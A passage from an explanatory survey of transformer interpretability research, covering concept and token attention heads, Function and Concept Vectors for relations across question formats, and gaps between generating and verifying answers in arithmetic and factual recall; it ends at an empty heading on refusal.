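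The separation also depends on the model. It is clear in both Llama models, although capitalisation in Llama-3-8b seems to use both sets of heads. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also damages nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms, which leaves a single dissociation at best. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They point out, however, that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, so Pythia's two routes may not have fully separated.

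Word length might explain some of the difference, because translation involves many multi-token words and the researchers used such words to find the concept heads. When they repeated the ablations on single-token French words, the concept heads mattered less to translation, but a gap remained between translation and verbatim copying. Token heads may help translate very short words.

Backup routes are a concern here too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that various models got from repeated text. The figure was lowest in GPT-2-large, apparently because other heads compensated. Token heads may therefore contribute to translation even though models can still translate without them. Feucht and colleagues ablated the two sets of heads separately. If these are the only two routes,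 ablating both together should stop the model from copying English words, and that result would strongly support the theory.

### Moving a meaning into another language

The ablations show that translation needs the concept heads, but they don't show what these heads write to the residual stream. The heads could write the translated word itself, or a meaning that the model later expresses in whichever language the prompt requires. A patching test distinguishes between these possibilities.

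The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a prompt with five example translations from Spanish to Italian, followed by a new Spanish word such as "niño" (child). A second prompt asked it to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They then patched the outputs of the top concept heads from the end of the first prompt into the end of the second. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". If the heads had carried the Italian word, the answer should have been in Italian.

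The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, the same number that best separated translation from nonsense copying. Similar patches worked in Llama-3-8b and with two other sets of languages, to varying degrees. These results are good evidence that the heads' output does not depend on the language of the answer. They are weaker evidence that it is neutral between all languages, because a representation closer to English than to Chinese could give the same results. The researchers expect some bias towards English.

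A different patch changed the language instead. The combined output of Function Vector heads drives a task, such as translating into English. Patching these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the original German word into English. The same kind of patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese failed to produce Italian. Where this works, the model seems to represent the word and the task separately, but the heads that carry them overlap. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head is also the highest-scoring Function Vector head.

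### One concept twice, or a spelling and a meaning

A state instantiates the concept "waxwing" only if it still tracks the concept when the word's form changes. The token heads don't meet this condition. A head that copies "ax" would do the same in the middle of a nonsense string, and it doesn't help when the answer is in Russian. One route therefore carries information about a word's tokens and the other about its meaning, and only the second instantiates the concept. English copying still works when either route is ablated because both can produce the same output, but this doesn't mean that the model represents the concept twice.

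A word with several meanings also shows the difference between copying tokens and copying meaning. Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of the concept heads into a single matrix and applied it to the last token of "cardinals". Depending on the prompt, the readout concerned sport, Catholicism or birds, although the tokens were the same each time.

The concept heads may carry something more specific than meaning, though. With the token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b still copied English words. If the remaining heads carried only meaning, the model should sometimes have written "jacket" for "coat". Either the concept heads also specify which word to use, or some token copying survived the ablation. The search favoured heads that identify exact words, because it used mostly names, which rarely have synonyms.

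Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to look for the two kinds of information in the activations. An attention head multiplies what it reads by a value matrix V and an output matrix O, so the product OV determines what it can pass on. They added up the products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

L = Σ OV, summed over the 80 heads

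Applying L to an activation keeps the information that these heads usually copy. The researchers then tested analogies by adding and subtracting activations. If L extracts meaning, Athens − Greece + China should land nearest to Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the concept matrix, compared with 47% for the untransformed activations. A matrix built from token heads did better on analogies about a word's form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verbs worked only with the token matrix, perhaps because a verb's plural form reflects grammatical agreement and adds nothing to its meaning.

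Accuracy held up when the researchers reduced each matrix to its 256 strongest dimensions out of 4,096. So one activation contains both kinds of information, and a fairly small part of the space is enough to read each. The two parts may overlap, though, so the two kinds of information may not be separable. To show that they are, a researcher would have to erase the token information from an activation and check that the analogies about meaning still worked. Feucht and colleagues cite evidence from McLaughlin and colleagues that models also represent how words sound, so there may be more than two kinds.

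### Training without copying, and larger models

In OLMo-2-7b, some of the best concept heads scored highly as token heads earlier in training, so the concept route might grow out of the token route. To test whether it has to, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but ignored its errors wherever an induction head could have predicted the next token, which was 31.7% of positions. At the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Ignoring errors at the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 training steps.

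Concept heads still developed. On 34 tasks whose answers the model had to generate rather than copy, such as naming capitals, the new model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the normal model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the worked examples, the new model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. So the concept route doesn't need a strong token route to develop, although it may still need a weak one, since some token copying remained. Both models did poorly on word translation, the task most relevant here, scoring 6.1% and 4.3%.

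Models also develop fewer token heads when they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. The rest of the network developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ran a related test on six newer and larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared no key words with it, so the model could answer only by understanding the fact. They scored each head by how much its output favoured the right answer when it read the fact. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Ablating 50 heads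 that an older method had chosen for literal copying reduced it only to 0.292.

The ablation that removed non-literal retrieval also damaged literal retrieval in five of the six models, though by less. Gema and colleagues conclude that their set contains heads that serve both. In several of the models, these heads are concentrated in late layers, whereas the concept heads in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are mostly in early and middle layers. The two methods may therefore be finding different steps of the same process.

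## Applying the same relation in different question formats

The concept heads in the previous section carry the meanings of words. Models also have to represent relations between words, such as "is the opposite of", and a prompt can express the same relation in several formats. An open-ended English prompt might read "hot → cold, tall → ?", and a French one "chaud → froid, grand → ?". A multiple-choice prompt lists possible answers, and the model has to give the letter of the right one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether a model represents the antonym relation the same way in each format.

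One study compared Function Vectors and Concept Vectors, which are both sums of attention-head outputs. A Function Vector comes from the heads that most strongly drive the model's answers, while a Concept Vector comes from heads whose outputs depend more on the relation than on the question format.

### How to build a Function Vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the Function Vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, and looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the position where the model answers.

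For antonyms, they first ran the model on prompts with correct example pairs and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", and the model could no longer infer the relation. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much this helped:

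effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

They averaged this effect over many prompts and tasks, and kept the heads with the highest averages. The Function Vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

Function Vector = Σ ā, summed over the chosen heads

where ā is a head's average output. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten heads were enough.

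Steering with the vector makes a model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, it raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Steering also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed sentences that began "When I think of the word" and went on to say what the word usually means. It gave the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector. Changing the labels and separators around the words did little to reduce performance.

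These results suggest that the Function Vector is a general representation of the relation, at least when the model has to produce the answer itself. The tests changed the text around a word but kept that requirement, whereas multiple choice requires the model to select from the answers it is given.

### Function Vectors for one relation point in different directions

Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations: antonym, synonym, translation, word to category, cause to effect, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice), 1,050 in total. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They scored the heads' causal effects on all three formats to avoid favouring one.

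They then computed a Function Vector for each prompt and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors clustered by format, with a mean similarity of 0.90 within clusters, even though the prompts expressed different relations. For a single relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. The paper shows this in its similarity matrices but doesn't give an average.

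Question format seems to matter more than language. In an earlier study of the two Llama models, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that Function Vectors for the same relation grouped together across languages when the questions were open-ended. The multiple-choice vectors formed a separate cluster, with antonym and category prompts mixed together.

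One possible explanation is that the model was preparing to output a letter rather than a word. The 2026 paper tested this with multiple-choice prompts that required the word itself as the answer, and the multiple-choice vectors still clustered together. Another possible explanation is that the model uses different heads for different formats. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were among the ten most effective in every format, so the researchers examined those three alone. Within multiple choice, the heads' outputs clustered by relation, so they carried information about the relation. But their outputs for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

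### Finding heads that ignore the format

To find heads with more consistent outputs, the researchers borrowed representational similarity analysis from neuroscience. It compares the pattern of similarities among a head's outputs with the pattern one would expect if the head tracked a particular property. Suppose a head produces outputs for four prompts, with these invented similarities:

| | Antonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple choice | Category, open-ended | Category, multiple choice |
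|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | | | |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| Category, open-ended | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | |
| Category, multiple choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

A second matrix, the design matrix, has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 otherwise. Below the diagonal, it has a 1 in the two cells that hold 0.8 and 0.7 in the first matrix, and a 0 in the other four. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of six numbers, which depends only on the order of the similarities. The two pairs that share a relation are the two most similar pairs, so the score is 0.83, the highest possible for this design matrix.

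Suppose another head had similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the pairs that share a format, 0.2 and 0.1 for the pairs that share a relation, and 0 for the rest. Its score would be 0. The head would still respond slightly to the relation, but much more strongly to the format.

The researchers did this for every head with all 1,050 prompts, and added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get Concept Vectors. In all four models, these tracked the relation more closely and the type of question less closely than Function Vectors did. This is unsurprising, since the researchers selected heads for that property. The existence of such heads is more informative. Their outputs still vary somewhat with format. In the 2025 study, Concept Vectors for the same relation had a mean similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

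The heads behind the two kinds of vector are mostly different. The table shows how many heads appear near the top of both rankings.

| Model | Shared among the top 5 | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two sets of heads are in similar layers. In the larger models, the top 100 heads of each kind overlap only a little, but still more than expected by chance. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about two heads in Llama 3.1 70B and about ten in the 8B model. So the separation applies to the very best heads of each kind, and some lower-ranked heads have both properties.

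Not every relation has heads like this. The 2025 study also tested "previous" and "next", using weekdays, months, letters, numbers, and sequences with a marker next to the target. No head scored above 0.16 for these relations, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal ones. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly, so a model can apply a relation well without a shared linear representation that this method can detect. On alphabet puzzles, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal order to zero after ten or more changes to the order, which suggests that it had memorised the list rather than learned a general idea of "next".

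### Steering with each vector

To compare how the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed two relations. Some examples paired English words with their antonyms, and others with their French translations. The unsteered model usually continued with a translation. The researchers steered it with an antonym vector at the last token and measured whether it became more likely to give an English antonym.

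On one prompt ending in the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a 49% probability to the first piece of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most with each vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Format of the prompts that supplied the vector | Function Vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
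| Open-ended French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The token "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", so the Function Vector from French prompts produced an antonym in the wrong language. The Function Vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start an answer such as "(a)".

Other relations and models showed the same trade-off, though less clearly. Function Vectors usually had larger effects when they came from the same format as the ambiguous prompt. Concept Vectors had smaller effects, but these depended less on which format the vector came from. In every model, steering with Concept Vectors from different formats also produced more consistent next-token probability distributions than steering with Function Vectors did.

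Part of the difference may come from how they built the vectors. They used one to five heads, depending on the model, for both Function Vectors and Concept Vectors, whereas Todd and colleagues used 20 for Function Vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model. Function Vectors built from more heads might transfer better. The 2025 study used many more heads for Function Vectors than for Concept Vectors, and both kinds lost nearly all their effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts.

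Concept Vectors also depend on the prompt. In the 2025 study, when the prompt contained no examples, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly about 58% of the time with Function Vectors and about 2% with Concept Vectors. A Concept Vector seems to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, while a Function Vector can introduce one. The prompt also determines the language of the answer, so a Concept Vector for antonyms doesn't just mean "give an English antonym". When the researchers wrote the ambiguous prompts in Spanish, Concept Vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

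### Instructions and worked examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted Function Vectors from written instructions, such as a request to map a country to its capital, and compared them with vectors from worked examples. The two methods shared seven of their 20 most effective heads in Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one, but sometimes adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so the benefit may come partly from a stronger intervention rather than from different information.

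In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the heads that drive behaviour do not always depend on the format. They applied the unembedding to individual heads' outputs and looked for words that described the task. For antonyms, some heads gave "opposite" and "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of the heads that gave such words were the same for instructions and for worked examples.

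Yang and colleagues also tested whether these heads affect the model's answers. They scaled up the heads' average outputs and inserted them into the model as it processed prompts that didn't specify the task. This restored between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs taken from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples had similar effects. A head can therefore represent a task consistently across two styles of prompt and influence the model's answers. But the main comparison was between open-ended prompts, so these heads might still behave differently in multiple choice.

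### One relation mixed with format, or two representations

Function Vectors for antonyms differ a lot between formats, perhaps because the model has a separate antonym representation for each format, or because it adds a large amount of format information to a shared one. Opiełka and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, in which Function Vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They argue that a shared representation of the relation should make the vectors similar.

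It might show up only very faintly, however. Suppose a vector has four coordinates, for antonym, category, open-ended and multiple choice. With invented values, the Function Vectors could be:

- antonym, open-ended: (1, 0, 3, 0)
- category, open-ended: (0, 1, 3, 0)
- antonym, multiple choice: (1, 0, 0, 3)

The two open-ended vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 although they represent different relations, while the two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 0.1 despite having the same antonym coordinate. A shared relation component and a format component three times as large would therefore produce the reported pattern.

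Some direct evidence also points to a shared component. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers took the heads' average outputs from multiple-choice prompts and inserted them, one head at a time, into open-ended English prompts with broken examples. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.23, so its output on multiple-choice prompts must contain information about the relation that the model can use in an open-ended question. In the opposite direction, the largest rise was only 0.02, which is little evidence on whether the model can use information from open-ended prompts to answer multiple-choice questions.

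Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to what a vector does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested how well steering vectors for 12 tasks transferred across eight wordings of each question. Each vector was the difference between average activations with and without worked examples, rather than a sum of head outputs. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the antonym vector gave 73.8% accuracy on its original wording and 74.4% on the others. After Nadaf controlled for task, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two wordings explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in how well a vector transferred.

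A more informative test would remove the effect of the format before comparing the vectors. For each format, a researcher would average the Function Vectors of all seven relations and subtract this average from each vector. In the example above, with only two relations, both antonym vectors would become (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), and their similarity would rise from 0.1 to 1. If the model had a separate antonym direction for each format, the vectors would stay at right angles after the subtraction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds Function Vectors from the difference between a head's output on a task and its expected output on general text, but subtracting the average for each format would target the format more directly.

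The subtraction assumes that relation and format add together, so the researcher should also test the result. They could take what remains of the open-ended antonym vector after the subtraction, add the multiple-choice average, and steer the model with the sum on multiple-choice prompts. If this worked as well as the original multiple-choice antonym vector, the same component would be enough for both formats.

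### Whether the Concept Vector is a second instantiation

Even if Function Vectors contain a shared relation, Concept Vectors might be another representation of it. They track the relation across formats, so they meet one condition for an instantiation. It is less clear which operation depends on them. Strong steering can affect a model through a direction that it doesn't normally use, and when head outputs were inserted one at a time, none of the top five Concept Vector heads was ever among the most effective.

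Removing whole groups of heads gives a different result. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) selected both kinds of heads for a task in which 17 models completed abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. Removing the heads with the largest causal effects reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. Removing the heads that represented the pattern consistently across formats reduced it by up to 20.7 points more than removing random heads, so these heads do contribute to performance, at least on this task. But the result isn't a double dissociation, because removing either group damages the same operation.

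Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possible roles for these heads. They might detect the relation and pass it to the Function Vector heads, which carry it out, or they might be a backup that works independently. If they pass it on, removing them should remove information about the relation from later Function Vector heads. If they are a backup, removing them should reduce performance more when the Function Vector heads have already been removed.

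Neither result would show that the two sets of heads serve different operations, because in both cases the model would only be applying the relation. A researcher could also ask the model to name the relation between several pairs of words, or to say whether two lists share a relation, and then remove each set of heads in turn. If removing the Concept Vector heads mainly damaged naming, removing the Function Vector heads mainly damaged application, and both sets also tracked the relation in new formats, that would be good evidence that the model represents the relation twice.

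## Producing an answer and checking one

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false, it answered "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* and measure how often such inconsistencies occur. They had GPT-4 write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then asked it which was which. Its judgments matched its own answers on 95.3% of factual questions but only 75.6% of arithmetic ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

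Those models are long out of date, but the example raises a question about internals. Producing an answer and checking one both seem to require the right answer. If a model gets it from the same internal state in both cases, it is odd that the results disagree.

### Finding a circuit for each operation

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits behind producing an answer and checking one in four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and 28 or 32 layers. Their prompts describe someone who has 5 apples and buys 8 more, then give a worked solution ("5 + 8 = 13. So she has 13 apples") and end with "The above reasoning is". The model should continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Some solutions contain a wrong number, either in the equation or the final sentence.

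The researchers used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between two components matters. They ran the model on a solution with an error and on the same solution without it. For each connection, they estimated what would happen if the value from the first run replaced the value from the second:

effect of a connection ≈ (z_error − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z

where z is the value passing along the connection and P is the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid". This is a linear approximation, so it can miss connections. They then kept the strongest connections until these alone reproduced 99–101% of the difference in the model's preference. Between 100 and 900 were enough, less than 0.1% of the total.

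To find the circuit for computing, they cut the prompt off after "5 + 8 =" and compared it with "3 + 9 =". Most of the checking circuit was in the middle layers, at the position of the final number, while most of the computing circuit was in higher layers.

### Heads that compare digits

The checking circuits contain what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These attention heads link the number in the equation to the number in the final sentence, and attend strongly when the digits match. Other heads respond when the digits differ, and neither kind requires the value of 5 + 8.

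If the models rely on these heads, they should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. So she has 16 apples." The table shows how often each model was right about both a faulty solution and its correct counterpart.

| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
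| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 41% |

All four models gave the right sum every time when they had to produce it themselves.

While a model read a solution with 16 in both places, the researchers also replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a solution whose numbers differed. The models then detected many more of the errors. This shows that the heads influence the verdict, but the researchers multiplied the patterns by more than three, which makes the intervention stronger than anything the heads do normally. The intervention also gave the models a false signal that the two numbers differed, and didn't make them check the sum.

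### One sum through both routes

Suppose Qwen-2.5-1.5B reads "5 + 8 = 16. So she has 16 apples." The model splits 16 into the tokens "1" and "6". When it reaches the "1" in the equation, its higher layers favour "3" as the next token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes this step in more detail. It identifies separate groups of feed-forward neurons for each digit of a sum, and changing one group changes its digit without changing the others.

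The prediction was correct for the sum, but the next token in the prompt is "6". When the model later reaches the second 16, heads in layers 12 and 13 compare it with the first. Both digits match, so the model classifies the reasoning as valid. If the final sentence had contained 13 instead, the 3 would not have matched the 6, and the model would probably have classified the reasoning as invalid.

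The order of the layers explains why these heads don't use the 3. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even between token positions. A head in layer 12 can read what layer 11 wrote at an earlier token, but not what layer 22 wrote there. Probes for the correct sum succeeded only in the higher layers of this model, which is too late for the comparison.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the residual stream from layer 22 at the "1", where the model has just computed that a 3 should follow, and adding it to layer 1 at the "6". The model's accuracy on these errors improved by around 81%, and it detected errors in the equation alone nearly as well as before. Similar transfers helped the other models, although Llama improved less. So the checking route can use the correct sum if it arrives early enough.

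However, this explanation is incomplete. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so the layers after layer 22 could still compare the sum with the written number before the model outputs its verdict. The experiments don't show why training didn't produce this comparison. The probe results are also mixed. Phi-3-Mini, which detected the most repeated errors, carries some information about the sum in its middle layers, but so does Qwen-2.5-Math, which detected the fewest.

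### A sum and a shortcut

The consistency heads represent whether two written numbers match. A match usually goes along with a correct solution, but it is a different property from correctness. In the terms of the first section, the checking route is a heuristic, and only the computing route instantiates the sum.

The choice of prompts may have favoured this result. To find the checking circuit, the researchers used errors that can be caught by comparing digits, and kept only prompts that the model judged correctly. They could easily have missed a circuit that recomputes the sum. ChatGPT's mistake about 7+8=15 must have a different explanation, because that prompt contains only one answer and no second number to compare it with.

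Models may hold information about their errors even when they don't act on it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit additions and could read out both the model's answer and the correct one, even when the two differed. Other probes predicted whether the model's answer was right with over 90% accuracy. The probes don't show that the model itself uses this information, but Sun and colleagues used it by asking the model to redo the steps a probe flagged.

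The evidence for separate routes is also structural rather than a double dissociation. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't report whether the model can still add with the consistency heads disabled, or whether it can still compare digits with the computing circuit disabled. Both seem likely, given how far apart the circuits are.

### Recalling a fact and recognising it

With facts, by contrast, models are usually better at checking answers than producing them. Similarly, people often find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A computational gap arises when a solution is harder to find than to check, as with many puzzles. An aesthetic gap arises when a model can recognize good writing but can't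 write anything as good.

They studied factual gaps by teaching models invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used 25 facts in each of six categories, with ten differently worded training sentences for each fact. These sentences only stated the facts. The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. After each pass through the training sentences, they asked the model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was correct.

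All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure for a disease but could not name it when asked, and this was not visible in the training loss. When the researchers continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. When the researchers instead trained a model on a new cure for the same disease, it began to name the new cure but accepted both as correct.

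Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models, using facts that vary in how much people write about them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Verification accuracy therefore averaged 84%, but comparing that with 50% overstates the advantage of verification, because guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an exact score. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, verification scores (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68, which roughly halves the apparent gap.

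### One stored fact, two thresholds

Davidson and colleagues conclude that recall and recognition are distinct capabilities with different learning dynamics. This describes the behaviour reasonably well, but it doesn't require a model to have two representations of each fact.

Suppose a model stores a single link between the disease and the drug, with a strength from 0 to 10. It accepts the drug when the strength is at least 3, but names it only when the strength is at least 6, because the drug has to rank above every other possible answer. As training strengthens the link from 0 to 8, the model accepts the drug before it can name it. If other training then weakens the link, the model stops naming the drug while it still accepts it. If the new cure has a link of 8 and the old one still has 4, the model names the new cure and accepts both. In this invented example, a single store reproduces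 all three findings.

A model might also recognize a correct pairing without having learned the link between the two names. To check that training hadn't made the models accept Hoibalbali as a cure for everything, the researchers asked whether it cured real diseases such as malaria, and the models mostly rejected this. But a model that accepted any pairing of two names from its training sentences would also reject malaria, which wasn't in them. A stricter test would teach the model several invented cures and ask it to reject the wrong pairings among them.

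The threshold account would be hard to defend if a model could reliably produce a fact that it then rejected. *The Future of Facts* also calls for research into the mechanisms behind the gap, and its invented facts would suit such research. A researcher could find the internal states that link the disease to Hoibalbali when a model names the cure, replace them with the states for another cure, and see whether the model's verdicts also change. If they do, recall and recognition probably share a representation.

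### A stricter measure of the gap

The usual measures ask only whether a model accepts its own answer or the correct one. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compare the two operations over a whole range of possible answers, including unlikely ones. For each candidate answer A, they compute two log-odds:

generator score = log [P(A) / (1 − P(A))]

validator score = log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

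The first score comes from a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of", and the second from a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The researchers argue that the two scores should rise and fall together if the model is consistent, so they measure the gap by the correlation between the scores.

The three models tested had 2 or 3 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 for questions about categories and 0.58 for synonyms. It was 0.19 for trivia questions, where the data contained only correct answers. The model answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". "Fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

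RankAlign takes two questions and trains the model to give a higher probability of "Yes" to the one whose answer has the higher generator score. It increased the correlation by an average of 0.318. The abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%, but a 0.318 rise in correlation is not the same as closing 31.8% of the gap. For the category questions, for example, the correlation rose by 0.18, from 0.76 to 0.94, which closed about three quarters of the gap to a perfect 1.

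The method also worked for category questions about words that were not in the training set, so the model hadn't just memorised which pairs to rank higher. But on trivia questions, it lowered a measure of how highly Gemma-2-2B ranked the correct answers from 52.8 to 9.6, although the Llama models' scores fell only slightly.

### Helium, oganesson and what a gap can show

High correlation may be the wrong goal, because generator scores mix correctness with frequency. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, illustrates this with a request for an example of a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but a model should be far more likely to say helium. A similar problem arises when one answer has two names, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

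They work out what the scores would look like for an ideal agent that has one set of beliefs and never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. For this agent,

P(says A) = P(A is correct) × P(chooses A, given that A is correct)

where the probabilities of correctness reflect the agent's own beliefs. If the agent is 98% sure of both gases but would choose helium half the time and oganesson once in a thousand times, it says helium with probability 0.49 and oganesson with probability 0.00098. The first is 500 times the second, although the agent's beliefs about the two are identical. A gap between generator and validator scores therefore doesn't show that a model represents anything twice.

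Rodriguez and colleagues correct for frequency by asking the model for an incorrect answer as well:

corrected score = log P(A, when asked for a correct answer) − log P(A, when asked for an incorrect answer)

A common word gets a high probability in both cases, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage. The correction is approximate because it assumes that an answer's frequency affects both requests equally. Training with the correction improved the correlation by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method on tests of instruction-following and coding.

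The same equation shows why the arithmetic results are harder to explain away. When a question has only one correct answer and one way to write it, the agent always chooses that answer if it believes it is correct. The last term is then 1, so the probability of saying an answer equals the probability of accepting it. A model that always gives 13 for 5 + 8 should therefore never accept 16. The four small models usually did accept it, and frequency can't explain why.

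Even this shows only that the models were inconsistent. They could have had a single representation of 13 that the checking route didn't use, which is roughly what the circuits show. There is no comparable circuit evidence for or against this in the case of facts.

### Judging text in larger models

Bertolazzi and colleagues leave larger models to future research. The closest circuit evidence concerns judgments about text rather than sums. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters as they judged properties such as grammaticality, similarity and sentiment. The task had two versions, one requiring a rating from 1 to 5 and the other a label, such as yes or no.

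The two versions shared a set of components in the middle and late layers, followed by separate components for each answer format. Feldhus and colleagues attribute some contradictory verdicts to these later, format-specific components. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This suggests that producing and checking may also disagree because a model translates the same judgment differently depending on the answer format.

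Removing the shared components severely damaged the models' judgments of text, but its effect on checking facts varied. Qwen2.5-7B still classified factual claims as true or false about as accurately as before, with 84.0% correct compared with 81.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78.5% to 47.5%, close to guessing. The paper counts both models as modular because removing random components did at least as much damage on average. This is a weak test, because random removal reduced Qwen2.5-7B to about 20% on four-option questions about clinical knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. Checking may therefore involve several different operations, and understanding a circuit for judging prose could reveal little about how a larger model checks a sum.

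## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Chat models can judge whether a request is harmful and can refuse it. The two usually go together because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so one internal state could be responsible for both.

### One direction for refusal

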